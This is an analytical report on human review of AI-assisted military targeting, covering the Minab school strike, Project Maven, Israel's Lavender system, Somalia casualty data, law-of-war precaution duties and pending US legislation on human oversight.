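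Investigators would also need to know each day's threshold and how many people reviewers rejected. If the number of rejections stayed the same as the threshold fell, that would suggest reviewers were not noticing the weaker cases.

The sample that produced the 90 percent figure could be especially useful because it contains errors the staff had already found. Suppose it covered 400 people, 40 of whom were not militants. Checking that a target was male could have caught at most a quarter of the errors if 10 of the 40 were women, and none if all 40 were men. The military could do this calculation without revealing how Lavender works.

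Approval logs could not show how many of the dead were militants. The military had reportedly stopped checking who was killed in strikes on junior targets. Counting the militants would therefore require matching the approved names and addresses with records of who died in each house, and some bodies were still under the rubble when Abraham published his investigation.

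## US combat operations: the Minab school strike and the Somalia records

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base, although a fence had separated the two for about a decade. Researchers have named nearly everyone the strike killed, and reporters have reconstructed much of the mistake behind it, whereas the Israeli officers who described how they approved targets could seldom say who had died.

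### More than 1,000 targets on the first day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* gives a total of 5,500 for March 11, and Central Command figures reported by Vision of Humanity show that the total had passed 13,000 by April 9. The pace therefore fell to a little over 400 targets a day between the opening day and March 11, and to about 260 a day after that. US forces hit more than twice as many targets on the opening day as Israel did on an average day in its first five weeks in Gaza.

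*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to recording the damage afterwards, so the figure does not show how many targets Maven proposed.

In March, Admiral Cooper promised that people would always make the final decisions and said that AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. In April, he told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. He did not say in either statement how many people made these decisions or how much time they had.

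The strike rate doesn't answer that question either, because a fixed site such as a naval base can be on a target list for years before anyone attacks it. Minab was on such a list, and its file was wrong for most of that time.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, on the same block as buildings the navy still used. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues) uses satellite images to date the fence between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. According to Bloomberg, the walls and separate entrances were finished in 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. Reuters found after the strike that the school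 also had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Others reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

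The Defense Intelligence Agency's data labeled the school building a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the strike coordinates. Barnes and colleagues explain that intelligence officers are expected to check old data from the agency against newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. By March, investigators had not established why nobody did this, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information.

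The Decoder reports that the images used were seven years old. If so, they were taken in about 2019, after the walls, the paint and the soccer pitch had appeared. Someone who looked closely at even these old images and asked what the building was might therefore have recognized it as a school.

At least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school late in the morning. The war had already begun, and teachers were calling parents to collect their children. One teacher said the second missile came less than a minute after the first.

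Airwars (2026), a British group that investigates civilian casualties, puts the death toll at 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children. It has identified all 157 people in its minimum count by name. In April the Minab prosecutor reduced an earlier official figure of 168 to 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Iranian officials had told reporters in March that at least 175 people died, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Egypt Independent, citing Iranian state media, reports that 168 children and 14 adults died, but 168 was probably the earlier total for all deaths, including adults.

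The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump told reporters on March 7 that it was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica, although the US was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. In May, Cooper testified that his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 reported incidents of civilian harm and that only Minab "correlated" with an American strike.

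### What Bloomberg reported about the inquiry

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but in September 2026 Bloomberg reported what officials involved in it had found. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report. Erfan's newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration, and the headline goes further than the article. The article describes over-reliance on AI as one of three failures, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who try to prevent civilian harm.

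The order for a large assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars. With Maven's help, they built and vetted target lists in minutes, a task that used to take hours. As in the US exercises, some of the time saved may have been clerical, so these figures do not measure how long anyone spent judging the Minab target.

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. This would be an omission error, similar to what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had feared would happen when officers trust a system to cross-check everything.

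Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may be correct, but there is still a serious problem if the company thought the staff were checking the data and the staff thought the software was, because then nobody was checking it.

Three people gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, but that the military repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* attributes the decision to senior commanders.

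These accounts may describe different software, since the platform with the alerts may not have been Maven. They could also describe different warnings. A program can easily flag that a file is seven years old without detecting that a building in it has become a school. Perhaps commanders dismissed warnings about old files while the staff waited for warnings that a building's use had changed.

The difference affects what could have prevented the strike. If the staff relied on Maven for a warning it was never designed to give, better training or software might have helped. If commanders went ahead despite warnings, the officers below them may have had enough information but not enough authority, in which case more warnings would not have helped.

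The staffing cuts are better documented than their effect. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about 90 percent of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Air Force Times, citing Politico, also reports the cut from ten to one but calls the group a "civilian casualty assessment team". If the team mainly assessed casualties after strikes, the nine people cut might not have looked at this target anyway. If it also reviewed targets beforehand, the cut made a thorough review of the first day's list impossible. Working 12 hours a day for the last two days, ten people could have spent about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, compared with about 86 seconds for one person.

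### The case against blaming AI

Two weeks after the strike, anonymous officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a common human error. Albergotti (2026) makes the same argument in more detail in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

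According to this account, the Minab compound was probably a deliberate target, on a list that the US had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. Human analysts failed to notice the new walls or record public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images and search far more public information than people can.

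The building was already mislabeled in old data before Maven existed in its present form, and an ordinary internet search might have exposed the mistake. In 1999, long before such software existed, outdated maps led the CIA to give the US military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some staff in 2026 reportedly assumed that Maven would flag a problem.

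But how a mistake entered the database does not explain why nobody caught it before the strike. In the override-rate formula, the old label contributed to *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. Haste, reliance on software and ignored warnings would have reduced *d*, the chance that a reviewer stops a wrong recommendation. So even if people caused the error, over-reliance on AI may be partly to blame for the failure to catch it.

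Albergotti's account is also weaker on the last days before the strike. It relies mostly on people describing what reviewers normally do 24 to 48 hours beforehand. Bloomberg had six more months and sources inside the inquiry, so its account deserves more weight on this point, although the inquiry's report could still contradict it.

### Whether a language model nominated targets

The Washington Post, citing two people, reported in March that Maven, "powered by Claude" (Anthropic's language model), had suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026).

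Barnes and colleagues write that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents. The Decoder claims that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, more than the "hundreds" the Post reported, and may have confused the number suggested with the number struck.

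Some of this disagreement may be about the word "suggested". If Maven selected 300 sites from an existing military database and ranked them, one person could say it suggested 300 targets and another that it created none. The distinction is less important for a reviewer than it sounds, because a ranking can determine which sites the military attacks on the first day, even if analysts added every site to the database years earlier.

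It is also uncertain whether software selected the school. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Central Command's preliminary assessment said that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Barnes and colleagues, who describe the preliminary findings in more detail, trace the target label to the Defense Intelligence Agency and the coordinates to officers. The evidence that old military records identified the school as a target is much stronger than the evidence that a language model did.

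Software may still have made the old label more convincing. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If that evaluation used the database's description of the school, it would have treated the building as a military site. A reviewer might then have seen a target, a recommended weapon and a favorable legal analysis, all based on the same wrong entry.

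### Which review could have caught the mistake

Several people had a chance to correct the file or question the target. The table shows what could have helped them and what reportedly went wrong.

| Step | What could have revealed the school | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note in 2019 | The analyst had seen the changes | The tool had no link to the target database |
| Later reviews of the building | Satellite images and the school's website | Nobody updated the database |
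| Central Command's preparation of the target | Newer images and, according to CNN, alerts about old intelligence | Nobody verified the label |
| Optional vetting by intelligence agencies | Analysts outside the command | It is unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Civilian-harm review | Public information about nearby civilians | Nobody from this staff reviewed the site |
| Last check before launch | A current image of the building | A cruise missile has no pilot to look at the target |

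The 2019 analyst, working seven years before the rush to prepare for war, came closest to a substantive review. The analyst had the time and skill to notice the change, and a source that contradicted the label, but lacked the authority to remove the building from the target list, or at least a way to reach someone who had that authority.

Central Command had the best remaining chance to catch the error when it prepared the target. Officers there could have compared the building's label with a recent image, which need not have taken hours, and someone in the command had the authority to take the building off the target list. The soccer pitch and painted walls would not have proved that the building was a school, but they should have prompted a search that did.

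If a reviewer needed 10 minutes to compare each of the first day's 1,000 targets with a current image, checking the whole list would have taken 167 hours. Seven people working 12 hours a day could have finished in two days. But a target can contain several buildings. The strikes in Minab hit the school and at least six buildings in the military compound. If every target had seven buildings and each building took 10 minutes, finishing in two days would have required about 49 people.

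The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at US commands, according to Barnes and colleagues. Not all of them were free or trained for this work, and current images of every building may not have existed. A basic check of the whole list may still have been possible, and a short-staffed team could have started with the oldest files, since a file's age is one of the few warning signs that can be checked without AI.

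A shortage of skilled people may have been a greater constraint. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

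Vetting by outside agencies might have helped, but if they had confirmed the target from the same database, they would have repeated the original error. To catch it, they would have needed a new image, the 2019 note or public information about the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before first-day strikes. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included the optional vetting.

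The commander who approved the strike probably had the least chance of catching the mistake, because the Minab entry would have looked like an ordinary naval site in a list of 1,000 targets. No public record shows who gave the final approval or how long it took.

### What the military learned after the strike

An investigation can help reviewers even after a strike has killed people. AP (2026) reported that US officials had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target.

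In the next stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually review all the available intelligence about a strike. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports that the military had still not ordered this review by early July. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation that began in March. Others said Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved, even though commanders still attacking Iran could have used the information.

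The independent investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. Officials then wanted to examine mistakes going back years, which plausibly explains some of the delay. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure in July to publish the results. The restrictions affect more than public accountability, because officers cannot learn to look for old labels if only a few people may know that one caused the last mistake.

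### Software that reviews the intelligence again

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. Palantir says the new functions can find problems that human reviewers missed.

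The military has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Some experts had suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having a person review anything odd. Such a check could well have caught the Minab mistake, since the school appeared in a business listing.

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 planned targets, 20 have become civilian sites. Software flags 100 targets, including 16 of those 20. In 50 hours, analysts can spend half an hour on each flagged target and, if they judge every case correctly, remove 16 mistakes. Reviewing the whole list in the same 50 hours would allow only 3 minutes per target. The software would be a large improvement even though 84 of its 100 warnings were false.

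The other four mistakes would be among the 900 targets without a warning. Reviewers might now check those targets less carefully, as Skitka's students did when they had a cockpit aid, because a system designed to find stale intelligence had not flagged them. In the Minab case, some staff reportedly trusted Maven to warn them before it had this function. They have better reason to trust it now, so a missed warning is more dangerous.

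The changes therefore add human checking where a flag leads someone to investigate, and probably reduce it elsewhere. The stronger refresh procedures could prevent that reduction if they require a person to compare every planned target with a recent image. They would be much less useful if a reviewer only had to confirm that Maven had raised no warning. The published descriptions do not specify which check the procedures require, how many people do the work, or whether Central Command has replaced the nine people it lost.

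Maven also cannot correct the military's official database. If it identifies a building as a school, a person must change the record, or another system may use the old label again. The 2019 analyst's discovery did not help because no one corrected the record. If CNN's sources are right that commanders ignored earlier alerts, someone must also have the authority to stop a strike when a warning appears.

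As a stronger remedy, Hudson proposes a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would give reviewers time to find other targets with the same problem. It could also give the enemy time to move weapons or attack, so commanders would resist applying it to a whole campaign. A narrower rule could suspend strikes on planned targets whose files were as old as the one that failed.

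### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single strike that drew attention because it went terribly wrong. Comparing many strikes could show whether civilian harm changed when the military began using Maven. Shabibi (2026) attempts this comparison for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars.

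Manson reported that Maven's computer-vision software reached Baledogle, a base in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars had records of alleged American strikes there since 2007, drawn from official announcements and sources outside the US military. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

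| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because the number of strikes rose. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The remaining 19 added deaths came from the higher death rate per strike.

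The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). A difference of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed, so the rise is only weak evidence that the risk increased.

In March 2017 the Trump administration also exempted parts of Somalia from targeting restrictions introduced under President Obama (Informed Comment, 2018). Those restrictions required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration let people lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven.

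The new rules applied to roughly the last nine months of the "before" period and to all of the "after" period. Comparing those nine months with the two years after Maven's arrival would be fairer, but it would leave even fewer strikes. Another option would be to study places where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive, if the fighting there was similar.

Maven could also have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. Adjusting for the number of strikes might therefore remove part of the software's effect. Shabibi could not separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not, because the military keeps this information secret. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of his investigation, concludes only that there is no evidence the software reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion but do not show that Maven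 caused the additional deaths.

The military can sometimes say whether it used AI in an individual strike. Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused a mistake in a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi on February 2, 2024. A Central Command spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI in targeting. Similar answers for the Somali strikes would allow a much better comparison.

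The software's accuracy in Somalia is also unknown. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had obtained thousands of hours of training footage. If the software was that unreliable there, analysts may have learned to ignore it. People using today's better versions have more reason to trust the output, so the early years in Somalia may be a poor guide to current reviews.

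### Why civilian deaths are a poor measure of review

Maven can identify an object correctly and still contribute to a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. Barakat, a farmworker, later said he was driving home with two friends when the attack killed them both and blew off his arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, checking that the software had found a real vehicle would not have prevented these casualties, because the mistake was about who was inside.

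Civilian deaths also depend on much more than how carefully people review targets. A simple way to separate the causes is

$$D = S\,[\,q\,h_w + (1-q)\,h_r\,],$$

where *D* is the number of civilian deaths, *S* is the number of strikes and *q* is the share of approved targets that are wrong. The average strike on a wrong target kills *h<sub>w</sub>* civilians, and the average strike on a right one kills *h<sub>r</sub>*. Better identity checks reduce *q*. They do not stop deaths near correctly identified targets, and looser rules can increase both *S* and *h<sub>r</sub>* while reviewers work exactly as before.

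Even *q* depends on what the software proposes, so it does not measure review directly. If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors without rejecting any good targets, about 5 percent of the approved targets will be wrong. If the software gets worse and 20 percent of its recommendations are wrong, reviewers must catch 80 percent of the errors to keep that share at about 5 percent. Civilian deaths per strike would then hardly change, even though the reviewers had become much better at catching errors.

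Counts of civilian casualties depend on who investigates. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' highest estimate was 6,800 percent greater, or about 138 deaths. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. This makes it harder to repeat Shabibi's comparison with newer software, just as the number of strikes has reached a record.

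A single strike can also dominate the death toll. The Minab strike killed at least 157 people, about twice the minimum civilian death toll from all 153 alleged strikes in Somalia during Maven's first two years there. If the building with the old label had been an empty warehouse, the same failure to check the label might have killed nobody, and there would probably have been no inquiry.

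## What law and military policy require of the person who approves

The law of war requires an attacker to check a target even if skipping the check would have killed no one. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

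Neither the US nor Israel has joined the Protocol, but both accept that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires them to take precautions before attacking. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats Article 57 as customary law. The duty covers planners as well as the person who approves the attack, so an approver who sees only a summary may be acting lawfully even if the staff who wrote it were not.

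The law judges people on what they knew or should reasonably have found out at the time. According to Just Security, the US considers the legal obligation met if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful. The commander who approved the Minab strike presumably believed that the building belonged to the navy. That belief was reasonable if the commander could count on the staff to compare old records with new images, and less so if the commander knew that the staff had a few days to prepare a thousand targets.

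If there is doubt about whether a school or another normally civilian building has a military use, the attacker must presume that it doesn't. This presumption protects civilians only if somebody has doubts, and a reviewer who never looks at a recent image of the building is unlikely to have any.

Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that when an army uses AI in targeting, the duty to verify must include making sure that the system is accurate and reliable. This seems right, but testing the system can't replace checking the target. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly tested Lavender, and the military accepted an error rate of about 10 percent. Commanders could use that figure to estimate how many people on the list were wrongly marked, but not to identify them. The duty in Article 57 applies to each attack, and the Israeli military says its analysts examine every target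 individually.

### Whether a faster tempo lowers the standard

Governments commonly define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Less checking is therefore usually feasible when there is less time. Lawyers disagree about what follows when the attacker caused the time shortage.

On one view, the pace of an attack is one of the circumstances that determine how much checking the law requires. A commander may want to hit a thousand sites on the first day because the enemy will otherwise launch missiles from some of them. Officers must then check as well as they can in the time they have, and under this view a mistake they still miss is not a violation.

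The opposing view is that an army may not create its own shortage of time and then use it as an excuse. Otherwise it could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software or dismissing reviewers. Article 57 offers some support for this view because the duty of constant care applies throughout planning, which includes choosing how many targets to attack on the first day.

The US would have trouble defending the Minab strike on either view. Just Security argues that even a standard adjusted for time and resources requires reasonably current data. The target was a fixed building that US satellites could observe, and its conversion to a school was visible in unclassified images. Even if the staff's time began only with the order in the last days of February, the US would have to show that it had no analysts or images to spare for a basic comparison.

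On the stricter view, a shortage of time in February is no defense, because the US chose the date and the number of targets, had cut the staff who try to prevent civilian harm, and had kept the wrong label for about ten years.

The choice between the two views matters more in cases like Lavender's. If a rocket launcher is about to fire, the enemy has caused the shortage of time, and either view allows a very short check. A suspected junior militant asleep at home usually creates no such urgency. The military could then defend short checks under the lenient view by citing the tens of thousands of names its officers had to review, whereas under the strict view it should have attacked fewer people or waited.

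The strict view goes too far if it makes every fast campaign unlawful. A better test would be how much harm would have come from delaying each strike to check the target. Waiting a day to hit a missile launcher could lead to many deaths, but one building at the edge of a naval base would still have been there the next day, so waiting would probably have done little harm. To apply this test, a staff would have to sort its targets by urgency, and software could help.

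Human rights groups and lawyers have pointed to other precautions that may have failed at Minab. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound, and that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions. Lawfare argues that calling the strike a mistake does not excuse a failure to keep "no strike" lists up to date. If separate people maintain a no-strike list, it could contradict a wrong entry in the target database.

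Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the later ones. If the missiles landed less than a minute apart, as one teacher recalled, nobody could have reassessed it. The only chance to take precautions would then have been before launch, when a single approval covered several missiles.

### Who could be punished

A country can violate the law of war without any individual having committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility, though the US is not a party to it. According to Just Security, an error caused by old records falls well short of that standard if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school.

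Other courts have set a lower standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. Under that standard, an officer who knew that many files were years old and dismissed warnings about them might be at risk of criminal liability. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes when a targeting error becomes a war crime as a central question in current debates about targeting law.

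Prosecutors could also try to hold commanders responsible for what their subordinates did. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the violation. Just Security describes a stricter test, that the commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the treaty applies the "consciously disregarded" test to civilian superiors. The lower standard for military commanders would probably not change the outcome, because a subordinate must still have committed a crime.

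Just Security describes dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But the offense applies only to service members, so it would not cover a civilian intelligence analyst or a contractor.

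An officer who had 90 seconds for each target could argue that a proper check was impossible, and the commander who set the pace could argue that verifying the label was the officer's job. If investigators accept both arguments, nobody will be held responsible for the lack of time.

### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The best-known US rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. People who authorize the use of these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

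The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that ranks targets for a person to approve seems to fall largely outside it. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out potential targets to an operator. Software built into a weapon could therefore qualify, and perhaps a version of Maven that passes an approved target straight to an artillery unit could too. In the strike on a school at Minab, however, the directive would have applied more to the design of the missile than to the list the target came from.

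Even for weapons, it is unclear what "appropriate" requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, complains that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The wording gives an inspector no way to determine that an approval was too quick. There is a case for keeping it flexible, however, because a crew shooting down incoming missiles cannot deliberate for as long as a staff planning next week's strikes.

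President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to complete it and required yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" and aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It defines terms such as reliability and controllability but not human judgment. Its accountability section holds commanders responsible mainly for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, not for verifying targets.

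Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives. Congress has addressed part of that problem by enacting a provision on notifying lawmakers of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*), but lawmakers would learn nothing from those notices about software the directive never covered.

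### What governments have promised each other

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Governments that endorse it agree that personnel who use military AI or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits, make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias.

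This is unusually specific for an international text because it identifies a way human approval can fail. But it isn't binding, and the remedy it proposes is training. In Skitka's experiments, teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third. Training would help less when officers have too little time, and it wouldn't help officers who are under orders to accept a list.

Allied policies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the British commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how long a review must take or what evidence the approver must see.

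The main UN talks, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal with autonomous weapons, so they leave out most software that sends a recommendation to a person. A treaty might make rubber-stamping more attractive if an army could avoid its restrictions by adding an approval button. A Human Rights Watch briefing on military AI (2026) is broader and covers both autonomous weapons and the digital tools Israel used in Gaza.

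When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

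An agreement on those terms would ban a machine that attacks entirely by itself. But the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name on Lavender's list was also involved in the decision, so the agreement would permit what he did.

### Whether a human-approval rule is too weak

At a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were concerned that targeting could become too fast for people to check (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

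Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) similarly criticizes the bills then before the Senate. Nearly all of them rely on human judgment as the main safeguard, but none comprehensively defines meaningful human control. An approver who sees only the final output may know nothing about the assumptions behind it. Green's broader objection that an ineffective oversight rule can legitimize bad software would also apply to these bills.

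Defenders of the present system reply that commanders remain accountable whatever tools they use. The White House memorandum refers to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". Accountability should make commanders more careful if they expect someone to investigate their mistakes, but the Pentagon had still not published its Minab inquiry by the fall, and it has cut the staff who assess civilian harm.

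They also argue that AI can improve verification. This reply is stronger because the software that Central Command improved after Minab can search for inconsistencies in far more files than people could read. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports legislative oversight but warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that unnecessary controls could cause missed opportunities. If a rule delayed software that would have detected the soccer pitch, people could die as a result.

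But better software doesn't show that the person who approves its output adds anything, even though it is a reason to use the software. If the software catches nearly all the errors and the approver catches none, the military should rely on testing the software and stop presenting the approver's signature as a separate protection.

### Measures before Congress

Most of the pending US measures are part of, or could be added to, the annual defense bill for 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 5 and the Senate committee approved its own on June 10. The bill was still pending on October 22, when the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include stronger protections in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The two chambers usually vote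 on a compromise in December or January.

The House version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He argued that a traditional planning staff has built-in checks because it includes many people with different expertise, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system weighed the same factors.

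Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill on July 17 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). Ansari (2026) drafted an amendment that would require a report on technical errors and on any targeting decision that AI made without human confirmation.

| Measure | What it would require | How an approval could still be a formality |
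|---|---|---|
| Senate defense bill | Commanders who can supervise, intervene in and stop the use of force; records of the data and logic behind target selection | The approver never opens the records |
| House defense bill | A wider Directive 3000.09, with rules on responsibility, audits, testing and training | The Pentagon writes the details and could keep them vague |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill | A non-AI source for each AI-generated target | The other source contains the same mistake |
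| Senator Schiff's bill | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | One commander signs for a class of a thousand targets |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Confident errors get no extra review |
| Ansari amendment | A report on AI errors and unconfirmed decisions | A single click counts as confirmation |

The requirement for a non-AI source comes closest to making approvers look at independent information. It would have helped with Lavender if it had made officers confirm each person's identity from human intelligence. But at Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency's old database was a non-AI source, so an officer could have checked Maven's entry against it, found a match and approved the strike. The rule would work better if it required a recent source separate from the one the software used.

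The Senate bill would also create a repository for failures and near misses. The repository could show how many errors reviewers catch if every wrong target they stopped counted as a near miss. Including only malfunctions would leave out cases in which a program worked normally but proposed a school as a target.

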